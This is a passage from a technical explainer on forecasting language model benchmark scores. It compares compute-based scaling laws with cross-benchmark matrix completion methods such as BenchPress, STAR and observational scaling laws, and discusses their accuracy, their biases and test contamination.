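Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors with a simpler completion method that has no separate offsets, and two factors gave the lowest error on hidden scores. On the logit scale, two was still best when they removed the 17 newest models from the table and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and two thirds of its own scores.

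They also looked at parts of the table with no missing scores, where two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation. This is weaker evidence because these parts are so small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors would explain all the variation among any six models.

The main factor is general capability. Models that rank higher on it tend to score higher on all 133 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are at the top of the May 2026 table, and Llama 3.2 1B is at the bottom. The other factor separates tests of coding and long texts from tests of web search and competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at the coding end, and GPT-5.4 is at the other end with several very small models. Because that is an odd grouping, the factor probably isn't a simple measure of what each model specializes in.

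The general factor helps explain why predictions work across subjects. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other benchmarks in the target's category, accuracy did not clearly change. A model's mathematics score can be predicted without other mathematics scores if there are enough scores on other tests to estimate the model's overall strength.

Earlier studies also found a few factors, though not always the same number. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's summary, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in a study of 29 models, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Burnham (2025) described scores as general capability plus a smaller factor that depends on the developer. The count clearly depends on which models and tests are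 in the table. (Observational scaling laws, a related method, connect factors like these to training compute.)

A general factor in benchmark scores could appear even if the models' underlying abilities were quite separate. Developers usually increase compute, improve their data and add post-training at the same time, which would raise scores on most tests together.

### How accurate are the predictions?

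BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points when half of each model's scores were hidden. Predicting each benchmark's average score for every model gave a median error of 10.0 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested the method on two tables built from other collections of results:

| Table | BenchPress | Median score of each benchmark |
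|---|---|---|
| HELM | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Every Eval Ever | 2.9 points | 7.0 points |

The errors are the same, but BenchPress adds much less on HELM, where a simple guess is already close.

The median error is also a poor guide to the worst cases. An interval that contains the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide, so if the forecast is 60%, the true score could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. This is too imprecise for a decision that depends on whether a model passes a particular threshold.

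Some predictions are much more reliable than others, and evaluators can to some extent identify the reliable ones in advance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small network to estimate each prediction's error from how much different prediction methods disagree and how much related data the table contains. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions that the network rated most reliable. An evaluator could accept these predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

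BenchPress is also fairly good at ranking models. It put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs that weren't tied. It therefore makes mistakes more often when models are closely matched, which is when people are most likely to want a test to show which is better.

### Choosing which tests to run

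If an evaluator can run only a few tests, it helps to choose ones that predict scores on many others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for such a set by starting with no tests and repeatedly adding the one that most reduced the median prediction error. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five, the median error over the table was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaced three of them with a coding test and two mathematics tests, had a median error of 4.55 points.

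Both figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the tests using the same table they used to measure the error, so the sets may suit those 84 models better than future ones. They also counted the scores on the five chosen tests as predictions with zero error. The average model has 31 scores in the table, so up to about a sixth of the scores counted as predictions for it could be results the evaluator already had.

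The search seems to have worked well. For the cheaper set, the researchers checked all 53,130 combinations of five tests from a list of 25, and the best had an error of 4.47 points, only slightly lower than the 4.55 points for the set the search chose. They still recommend repeating the search whenever the table changes.

### Predicting newly released models

In a stricter backtest by date, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. They predicted each model's scores from those of earlier models, plus 1, 5 or 10 of its own scores chosen at random.

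| Known scores | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

The first five scores clearly help a lot, but the figure for ten is misleading because the known scores again count as errors of zero. Suppose a model has 30 scores, of which 10 are known, and the errors on the other 20 are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on up to 10 points. The median of those 20 errors is 5.25 points. Adding ten zeros lowers the median to 2.75, although the predictions are no better.

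The effect is extreme for models with few scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. When 10 are known, the median of all 21 errors is the eleventh smallest. Ten of the errors are zero, so the median is the smallest error among the 11 real predictions. The reported median is 0.5 points.

Models with many scores give a better idea of the true accuracy, because ten zeros make less difference to them:

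| Model | Scores in the table | Error with 1 known | With 5 known | With 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Ten known scores still help, but an error of 4 to 6 points is a more realistic expectation than 2.57. (The 4.6-point result from the main test doesn't have this problem because it includes only hidden scores.)

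Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, predicted missing scores in an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. They removed about a tenth of the models at a time, revealed each removed model's scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks, and measured error only on the scores that stayed hidden. A method based on correlations between benchmarks did about as well as predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer, their neural network trained on artificial tables, had an error of 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for the correlation method.

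These results aren't directly comparable with BenchPress's, though they look much worse. Saha and colleagues used the root mean squared error, which gives large misses far more weight than a median does. They also didn't test the BenchPress method. Because two thirds of the table is empty, most models would have had results on only some of the 15 selected tests.

The same two methods were very accurate on a complete table of scores for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with errors below 0.3 standard deviations. Matrix completion seems to be much easier when the tests are similar and thousands of models have scores on all of them. Public results for the strongest models are far from meeting these conditions.

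### Using knowledge about the models

BenchPress uses only numbers, although a person would also consider the kind of model and what the benchmark tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether a language model could use that knowledge. For each hidden score, they gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models, and asked it for an estimate.

| Predictor | Median error |
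|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the names of models and benchmarks | 3.50 points |
| GPT-5.5 without names | 4.70 points |
| BenchPress | 4.63 points |

Without names, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress but needed a separate request for every score. It was clearly more accurate when given the names, possibly because it used general knowledge, such as which developers are strong at coding, or because it had memorized some of the published results. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and memorization wouldn't help predict a score that nobody has measured yet.

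In *STAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined matrix completion with written information and took more care to keep out known results. Their table has 285 models and 28 benchmarks, most of which test how well models understand images, charts and documents. They used 194 models released before January 2025 to predict the scores of 91 newer ones, with only one or two scores visible for each newer model.

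STAR first collects text about each model and benchmark, such as technical reports and model descriptions. For models, it uses only text from the first eight days after release, and it removes any benchmark scores. It turns the text into lists of numbers and uses them to adjust the factors in the matrix completion. A new model with one known score therefore starts with factors similar to those of models with similar descriptions. Next, GPT-5.1 compares the prediction with the scores of related models and suggests a correction:

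final prediction = statistical prediction + confidence × correction

If the statistical prediction is 60%, the suggested correction is +6 points and the confidence is 0.5, the final prediction is 63%.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 16.55 points |
| Average of the model's and the benchmark's means | 9.74 points |
| Matrix completion | 8.18 points |
| Matrix completion with text | 6.47 points |
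| STAR | 5.69 points |

Adding the text produced about two thirds of the improvement over plain matrix completion, and GPT-5.1's corrections produced the rest. The language model predicted very poorly when it had only written descriptions. STAR's error of 5.69 points isn't directly comparable with BenchPress's 4.83 for five known scores, because one is a mean and the other a median, and the tables are very different. But STAR is promising for the first days after a release, when a model has few published results.

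### Unusual models and old tables

Matrix completion works best when the table contains models with a pattern of scores similar to the target model's. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target's, the predictions got worse. Removing the other models from the target's developer had no clear effect. The typical error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times that for the easiest.

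A model trained almost entirely for coding, for example, might have excellent coding scores and mediocre scores on everything else. If its known scores are all from coding tests, and no earlier model has such a narrow profile, the method will treat it as a strong general model and overestimate its other scores.

The table also needs recent models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided their models into thirds by release date and used three known scores from each model in the newest third to predict its other scores. Their predictions were better when the table contained the middle third than when it contained the oldest third. Old models are less useful because the relation between two tests can change, for instance when developers start to train heavily for one of them.

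### New benchmarks

BenchPress can't predict a model's score on a benchmark that has no results, however many other scores the model has. The benchmark's column is empty, so there is no average to start from and no way to estimate the benchmark's factors.

The method can start from few results, however. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each and hid most of those scores. With 5 models' scores visible on a benchmark, the median error on the hidden ones was 5.8 points and the 80% interval was 32 points wide. With 20 visible, the error fell to 4.7 points and the interval to 23. All 23 benchmarks were popular and established, though, and a new one that tests something unusual could be harder to predict.

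STAR can try to predict scores on a benchmark that has no results, because it also uses a description of the benchmark. But a description often won't show how hard the questions are for current models, which is the main thing a forecaster needs to know.

### Missing and unreliable scores

The standard guarantees for matrix completion assume that scores are missing at random. But in public tables, popular models and benchmarks have far more results than others. Developers also decide which scores to publish, and they have a reason to leave out bad ones.

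Suppose a group of models would score anywhere from 40% to 70% on some test, but developers publish only results above 55%. The published scores average about 62%, while the average across all the models is 55%. Predictions based on the published scores will tend to be too high for the unpublished models. Hiding some published scores and predicting them can't reveal this problem, because the hidden scores went through the same selection. BenchPress's reported accuracy was measured only on published scores, so it has this limitation.

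The published scores also come from different test conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that different testing software can change it by more than 5. Some of BenchPress's 4.6-point error probably comes from these differences, which no method could predict from the other scores. Developers may also choose favorable settings for their own models. A prediction from this table therefore estimates the score that would be published, which may differ from the result of a careful independent test.

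Contamination, when a model has seen test questions during training, can cause larger errors. In the example with tests A, B and C, suppose contamination raised the model's score on A from 75% to 88%. The forecasts would then rise from 52% to 73% for B and from 29% to 50% for C, so an error of 13 points in the known score becomes an error of 21 points in each forecast. Using several known scores reduces the error, provided that most of them are accurate.

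The method can help check a suspicious score when that score is the one being predicted. If a published result is far above the prediction, the model may be unusually good at that test or may have seen the questions, and an evaluator can investigate.

### Models stronger than any in the table

These predictions matter most for new models that are better than all earlier ones, which may also be the hardest to predict. The clearest evidence comes from a slightly different problem, estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats this problem and filling in missing scores as two versions of one task, since both use earlier models' results to reduce testing.

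*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to some of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. Most of the methods select the most informative questions. A simpler method, which did better than most of them, picks questions at random and uses earlier models' answers to fit a regression from those questions to the rest.

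All the methods worked best when the new model was similar to earlier ones, and their performance fell sharply when it was more accurate than any earlier model. None consistently beat the simplest estimate, the new model's average score on a random sample of questions. That average requires no assumptions about earlier models, but it is noisy. With 100 questions and a true score of 50%, it will typically be off by about 4 points.

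The researchers then developed a method that did consistently beat the sample average, even for stronger models. It builds on augmented inverse propensity weighting, which corrects predictions using the errors observed in a sample. For example, if a regression predicts 60% for the full benchmark, but the model does 8 points better than predicted on the sampled questions, the corrected estimate is 68%. The gains were modest and still depended on how similar the models were.

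The same problem could plausibly affect predictions across benchmarks. If no earlier model has scored above 30% on a hard test, the table contains no evidence about how scores on it rise beyond that point. In the BenchPress results, however, the errors for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5, all among the strongest models of their time, were 5.9, 4.8 and 4.7 points when five scores were known, close to the median of 4.8 for all 27 models. A model's own scores on several tests already show that it is stronger than its predecessors. With only one known score, the errors for the three were between 9 and 14 points.

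This is limited reassurance, because each of these models was a moderate step beyond earlier ones and the test stopped at GPT-5.1. Zeng and Papailiopoulos left out later releases because the table available before those releases would have been almost the same as the full one. A model that improved much more on some skills than on others would be a harder test.

### How much of the disagreement is test preparation?

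The uneven test preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured may also explain part of the disagreement between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They first tested each model as released. Then, in an approach they call train-before-test, they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark, using practice questions separate from the test, and tested it again.

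| | As released | After the same extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Variation explained by the main factor, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation explained by the main factor, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Kendall's τ measures how often two benchmarks rank pairs of models in the same order. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means that they agree on 76% of pairs, and 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The increase was especially large for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

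After the extra training, the table of scores was close to rank one, meaning a single number per model explained most of the differences. Much of what looks like specialization in ordinary scores may therefore come from uneven preparation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that this could also partly explain the second factor in BenchPress.

The extra training also raised the rank agreement between a model's average loss on recent text and its average benchmark score from 0.55 to 0.84. For models without instruction tuning, loss before the extra training already predicted the ranking afterward well, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its benchmark scores.

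However, equal training removes real differences that a forecaster of released scores has to predict, so a second factor is still useful for forecasting them. The method is also hard to apply to the strongest models, because many commercial developers don't readily allow outsiders to train their models and many newer benchmarks have no practice questions. The models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters.

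## How do the two methods differ?

Scaling-law extrapolation can forecast a model's score before the model is trained, but only if the training recipe stays the same. Cross-benchmark prediction requires a trained model with some scores, but it can still work when the recipe changes. The two methods' forecasts agree when every model comes from one recipe and a single ability underlies all the scores, but differ when a developer finds a better recipe or prepares a model for a particular test.

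| | Scaling-law extrapolation | Cross-benchmark prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would this recipe score with more compute? | What would this model score on a test it hasn't taken? |
| Inputs | Model size, training tokens or compute, plus results from smaller models | Some of the model's own scores, plus other models' scores on the same tests |
| Earliest forecast | Before training | After the first tests on a checkpoint or finished model |
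| What must stay fixed | Training text, recipe, post-training and test conditions | The relation between scores on different tests |
| Cost | Training a ladder, often a few percent of the target's compute | Running a few tests on the target |
| Main sources of error | The fitted curve, the step from loss to score, wrong compute figures | Noisy or selectively published scores, too few similar models |
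| Typical failure | Forecast too low for a model with a better recipe | Forecast too high for a model that practiced for the known tests |

Cross-benchmark prediction costs little because developers and leaderboards have already paid for the scores it uses. But someone has to run a new benchmark on existing models before its scores can be predicted. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who train no models themselves, suggest in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough.

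### One case, worked both ways

Suppose a developer has trained three models with one recipe and run tests A and B on all of them. Test B is harder, and every model's logit on it is exactly one unit lower than on A. These are invented numbers:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Logit on A | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | −0.85 | 30% | 13.6% |
| 10²³ | 0 | 50% | 26.9% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.85 | 70% | 46.2% |
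| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 1.69 | 84.5% | 66.7% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.85 to the logit, so the developer can fill in the last row before deciding whether to pay for the run. The developer can't use cross-benchmark prediction yet because the 10²⁵ model has no scores. The gap between the tests could be used to convert the 84.5% forecast for A into a forecast for B, but that would still be a forecast from compute.

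Another developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOPs on better data, and it scores 80% on A. Nobody has run B on it. The compute curve gives 46.2% on B for any model with 10²⁴ FLOPs, because data quality isn't one of its inputs. The score on A has a logit of 1.39, so the logit on B should be 0.39, or 59.5%. If the better data made the model more capable in general, the forecast from A is right and the compute forecast is 13 points too low.

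Under the old recipe, a logit of 1.39 on A would take about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so the better data raised the score on A as much as 4.3 times the compute would have. Ruan and colleagues compare models from different developers in the same way, by calculating how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each one. The old curve for B also gives 59.5% at 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, but this isn't independent support for the forecast from A, because the compute figure came from the score on A.

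Finally, suppose the data was no better, but the developer had trained the model on many questions like those in A. The score on A is still 80%. If that training doesn't help with B, the model will score 46.2% on B, so the compute forecast is right and the forecast from A is 13 points too high.

### Telling better data from practice

A forecaster who knows only a model's compute and its score on A can't tell whether the model had better data or more training on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a classifier to separate models from before and after November 2023, using only each model's compute and benchmark score. The classifier was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores, but only 52.2% of the time, hardly better than chance, after the older models had been trained on similar questions.

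Suppose a third test, C, has a different format from A, and models' logits on it are normally 0.5 lower than on A. The model should score about 71% on C if its gain on A reflects general ability, but about 59% if the gain came only from practice on A-like questions. Running C before forecasting B would show which explanation is more likely, as long as the developer hadn't also prepared the model for C.

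Practice for A may also help on B, especially if the tests have the same format, so it doesn't always make the score on A misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found cases where the benefit carried over and cases where it didn't. The newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter. A forecaster who used the older models' results to convert a newer model's score from the letter format to the full-text format would therefore tend to predict too high a score, and the compute curve would give a more accurate prediction.

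But the practice questions for MMLU also helped on other tests. When the researchers rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the letter format, training every model on the MMLU practice set removed the newer models' advantage on both. If two tests use that format, a high score on one helps predict a high score on the other, even if the score comes partly from practice.

Giving every model the same extra training to prepare for the test would reduce the problem, but it takes a lot of compute. In this study, that training took about 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 400 for all the evaluations.

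### When the methods coincide

Ruan and colleagues write both methods as parts of one model, in which compute produces abilities and abilities produce scores. In a simplified version with a single ability S and all scores as logits, the equations are

S = ν + θ × log C

logit(A) = a + b × S

logit(B) = c + d × S

Here ν and θ describe how well a recipe turns compute into ability. The constants a and c describe how easy the tests are, and b and d describe how strongly the test scores depend on that ability.

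To forecast B from compute, substitute the first equation into the third:

logit(B) = c + d × (ν + θ × log C)

To forecast B from A, solve the second equation for S and substitute the result:

logit(B) = c + d × (logit(A) − a) / b

If the model follows the old recipe and its score on A depends only on S, the first expression in parentheses and the second divided by b both equal S, so the two forecasts are identical. In the worked case, b and d are 1, a is 0 and c is −1.

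A better recipe raises ν or θ. The compute forecast misses this if it uses the old values, whereas the score on A already includes it. Practice on A adds something to logit(A) without changing S. That distorts the forecast from A and leaves the compute forecast alone. The 80% model's logit on A is 0.54 higher than the old recipe would give, and the best forecast for B depends on where that 0.54 came from:

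| Source of the extra 0.54 | Actual score on B | Forecast from compute | Forecast from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 59.5% | 46.2% | 59.5% |
| Half better data, half practice | 52.9% | 46.2% | 59.5% |
| Practice on A-like questions | 46.2% | 46.2% | 59.5% |

In the mixed case, both forecasts are off by about 7 points. The score on A predicts B more accurately than compute does if more than half of the gain carries over to B, and less accurately if less than half does.

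Real models have more than one ability, but one often dominates. Ruan and colleagues examined the standard benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families, before instruction tuning. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three together explained about 97%. In each family they checked, the main component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a straight-line fit explained more than 90% of its variation. The two methods should therefore give similar forecasts for an ordinary model from a familiar family.

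The fact that models have several abilities matters less when they share a training recipe. If each ability rises steadily with log compute, they all rise together, and one score is enough to estimate all of them. Forecasts become less reliable when they apply that recipe's relation between tests to a model with a different balance of abilities, such as one trained mostly on code.

Measurement errors can also make the two forecasts differ. If A has 200 questions, a score of 80% will typically be off by about 3 points because of which questions are on the test, and this changes the forecast for B by about 4 points. Compute has no such error if the developer keeps proper records, but an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the forecast for B by about 6 points.

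### Causes and symptoms

A scaling ladder is a controlled experiment on the effect of compute, which the developer can choose, so its curve is evidence about what would happen if the developer used the same recipe with ten times the compute.

A model's score on benchmark A reflects its abilities, so it can be an excellent basis for predicting its score on benchmark B. But training the model to do better on A won't necessarily raise its score on B.

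Much of the correlation between benchmarks arises because larger training runs raise scores on most of them together. In an invented example, suppose differences in compute shift the logits of models' scores on two tests together, with a standard deviation of 1. Differences in training recipe also shift both together, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each test has its own independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between the tests is then 0.92 across all the models, but only 0.5 among models trained with the same compute.

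*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* looks for causal links between abilities, and treats the base model as another common cause of those abilities that researchers must control for first. For example, suppose some models come from a strong base model and others from a weak one. Mathematics and coding scores will be correlated across the two groups even if training a model on mathematics never makes it better at coding.

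Compute is also only a correlate of benchmark scores when the models come from different developers. In a causal diagram by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, a model's date affects both its compute and how much it is trained on test-like questions, and both of these affect its score. Compute may also affect the amount of such training, because a larger collection of training text probably contains more test-like questions.

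To separate these effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the results from before and after the extra training. They estimated how much of the newer models' advantage at equal compute came from practice:

| Benchmark | Advantage through practice | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.1 points | −0.4 points |
| GSM8K | 16.8 points | 0.0 points |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it assumes that the extra training is enough that more practice would no longer help, and that it has the same effect as practice during the original training. The GSM8K estimate is also uncertain enough that newer models could still have an advantage of about 6 points. On five harder benchmarks, the same kind of practice narrowed every gap, but newer models still had a significant advantage on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Better data or methods may account for some of that advantage,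 or the practice questions may not have been close enough to those tests.

Relations between benchmarks could also weaken because people use them to make predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that benchmark results influence what developers improve. If evaluators ran only the five tests that best predict the others, developers would have a reason to train for those five. If they did, high scores on those tests would be weaker evidence of high scores on the others. Evaluators would have to keep running some of the other tests to check.

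### Models stronger than any seen before

Both methods extrapolate when the new model is stronger than every earlier one. Cross-benchmark prediction uses the new model's own results, but it still assumes that the relation between the tests holds beyond the range of the data. In the worked case, no earlier model has scored above 46.2% on B. Suppose 40% of the questions on B require a skill that no model has yet. Scores on B might then level off at around 60% while scores on A continued to rise. Both methods would still forecast 66.7% for the 10²⁵ model, even if its score on A turned out to be exactly 84.5%.

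Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when estimating scores on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in images, from a sample of its questions. A regression had less than half the error of a simple sample average when the earlier models covered the full range of accuracy. But the regression's estimates became much worse for models above 80% when all the earlier models were below that level.

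Cross-benchmark prediction has the advantage that a model's known scores show whether it is unusually strong for its compute, whereas forecasting from compute alone means assuming that it isn't. However, a developer can tell before training starts how far a compute forecast extrapolates, while an evaluator has to run some tests on a new model to find out how far it falls outside the range of models in the score table.

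### Which plans and dates each can inform

A scaling law can help with decisions made before training, such as how much compute to buy or which recipe to scale up. Existing benchmark scores are much less useful for these decisions. Ruan and colleagues say that their method is mainly for studying what happens after the first stage of training, and doesn't directly help with decisions about that stage. A developer can't tell from a benchmark score whether they should have spent the same compute on a smaller model and more text.

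A safety team also needs a compute forecast if it has to prepare before a model exists. For example, it might want extra safeguards in place before any model scores 60% on B. Reaching that score with the recipe in the worked case takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so the team can base its preparations on the size of the planned run. A better recipe could reach 60% with less compute, and the team should prepare for that too.

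To turn a compute forecast into a date, a forecaster needs to know how fast compute and methods will improve. The last row of the first worked example requires ten times the compute of the row above it. If the compute of the largest runs grows 4.1 times per year, a rate estimated for notable models, reaching that level takes about 20 months. If better methods also triple the effect of each unit of compute every year, models reach the same score after about 11 months. Both cases use the same scaling law, so the nine-month difference comes entirely from the assumption about methods.

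Cross-benchmark prediction can't by itself forecast when models will reach a given score, because it has no input for time or future compute. It is useful in the weeks around a release, when an evaluator has some results and must decide which other tests to run. A developer can also use it during training to estimate a checkpoint's score on a test that is too expensive to repeat every week.

A forecaster who knows an existing model's compute can use both methods. For the model that scored 80% on A, the forecast from compute is below 50% on B, and the forecast from its score on A is above 50%. If a decision depends on whether the model scores above 50%, the evaluator should run B, because neither method can show whether the gain on A came from better data or from practice.

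## What happens when the two are combined or tested side by side?

Researchers have combined the two methods by using benchmark scores to measure a model's general abilities and then relating those abilities to training compute or release date. Across different developers' models, abilities measured this way predict scores on other benchmarks better than compute does. Forecasting scores for a model that doesn't exist yet is harder, because the forecaster has to predict its abilities first and then its scores from those abilities. In a backtest on leading models, the best version of this two-step forecast was typically off by about 8 points.

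### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues call their scaling laws observational because they fit them to models that other people have already trained. The full method describes each model with three abilities, or factors, and has three equations:

score on standard test i = γᵢ · S

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

score on target test = (1 − h) + h × σ(β · S + α)

S is the list of a model's three factors. The dot means multiplying each factor by its own weight and adding up the results.

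The first equation relates the factors to standard tests. Ruan and colleagues extracted the factors from the scores of their 77 base models on eight tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the one that explains the most remaining variation, and so on. The main factor is roughly an average of all the tests. The next emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the last mostly reflects programming.

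The second equation applies within a model family f, which has its own rate θ_f and starting level ν_f for each factor. The straight line fits the main factor better than the other two.

The third equation uses a sigmoid to convert the factors into a score on the test being predicted. The constant h sets a floor for the score, and it was 1 in most of the fits, which means no floor. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family, so models from all developers can go into one fit.

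Because the factors come directly from scores, the forecaster doesn't need to know a model's compute. For example, the published formula for GSM8K, when models write out their reasoning before answering, is

logit = 5.03 × MMLU + 2.04 × ARC-Challenge − 0.10 × HellaSwag + 0.96 × WinoGrande + 1.75 × TruthfulQA − 2.39 × XWinograd + 2.58 × HumanEval − 4.77

with each score written as a fraction. Llama 2 70B's scores give a logit of 0.42, which is a forecast of 60%. (XWinograd is a multilingual test. Its negative weight doesn't mean that learning languages makes a model worse at mathematics. The seven scores overlap so much that their individual weights have little meaning.)

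### Equivalent FLOPs

Logits are hard to interpret, so Ruan and colleagues convert them into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need for the same result. For GSM8K with written reasoning, the Llama 2 line is

logit = 2.04 × log₁₀(C / 10²¹) − 5.53

Solving for C gives a model's equivalent FLOPs. Llama 2 70B has about 8.2 × 10²³, close to the 8.4 × 10²³ that Meta used to train it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, took 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs to train, but its scores give an equivalent of about 1.3 × 10²⁴, more than 50 times as much. Ruan and colleagues think the Phi models look so efficient partly because their training FLOPs don't include the compute used to generate their synthetic training text.

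Equivalent FLOPs depend on the target test, since each target has its own weights. On a word-unscrambling task, the published formula puts Phi-2 at no more than about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. So it would be misleading to say, without naming the test, that Phi-2 performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 50 times its compute. The Llama 2 line is also fitted to only three models, and any equivalent above 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, the compute of the largest, is an extrapolation.

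The conversion is useful for predicting whether a technique will help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve for answering GSM8K questions directly, one for writing out the reasoning, and one for sampling five written solutions and taking the most common answer. Their formulas give these scores:

| Llama 2 equivalent FLOPs | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Most common of five |
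|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 7% | 19% | 20% |
| 10²⁴ | 18% | 64% | 70% |
| 10²⁵ | 40% | 93% | 95% |

Written reasoning helps much more as models get stronger, whereas taking the most common answer adds only a few points at any level.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of the other 30. The targets included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit by three quarters and removed GSM8K from the inputs, because the test would otherwise have been too easy.

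The factors predicted when scores would rise sharply, often from models that scored only slightly above chance. Curves based on training FLOPs had much larger errors. Across different choices of held-out models, the factors had a lower overall error than compute in seven of eight comparisons on the emergent tasks. Compute predicted the average score on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks reasonably well, which agrees with Owen's finding that averages are easier to predict from compute than single tasks.

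This comparison favors the factors, because the factor-based prediction uses the stronger models' own scores on standard tests, while the compute curve uses only training compute, which a developer could know before training. The result shows that a few test results predict the performance of a finished model from an unfamiliar developer better than compute does, but not that the factors give a better forecast before training. The compute curve also pooled many model families, so the comparison didn't test the factors against a scaling ladder.

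Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models from eight families. One was Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than 400 times the compute of the largest model in the main fit. The forecasts for the emergent tasks were accurate. The forecasts for GSM8K were reasonable and beat those from compute, although the curve for direct answers was somewhat off. This test is better evidence than an ordinary backtest because the researchers couldn't adjust the published formulas to fit the new results.

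They also predicted how well models would do as agents, which take many steps to complete a task, on two benchmarks called AgentBench and AgentBoard. The fit used weaker instruction-tuned models and left out GPT-4 on both benchmarks and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The forecasts for the omitted models were close, even though these models scored more than 10 points above those in the fit. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had a large weight in the predictions for both, so programming skill seems to matter a lot for agents.

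That result concerns only two of the strongest models of the time. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead of a tenth, the forecasts were too low.

### Observational scaling laws against matrix completion

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested observational scaling laws, the method of Ruan and colleagues, on their own table of scores. They hid the same scores as when they tested BenchPress, their matrix completion method. Observational scaling laws need every model to have scores on the same standard tests. Ruan and colleagues' tables were missing less than 5% of their scores, but this one was missing 76.7%, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos had to fill gaps before they could calculate any factors.

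| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.63 points |
| Observational, using the eight tests with the most scores | 5.94 points |
| Observational, after filling in the whole table | 12.17 points |

BenchPress can use any score a model has, whereas the eight-test version uses only scores from those eight tests. The observational method also fits a separate curve for each target, and some targets had fewer scored models than the curve had constants.

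BenchPress is therefore the better choice for filling in missing scores in a public table. But the hidden scores were chosen at random, so the table usually contained other models about as strong as the target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos think observational scaling laws are better suited to predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models. That seems plausible, since those laws assume a definite curve beyond the known scores, but this comparison didn't test it.

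### What a forecast of a future model still needs

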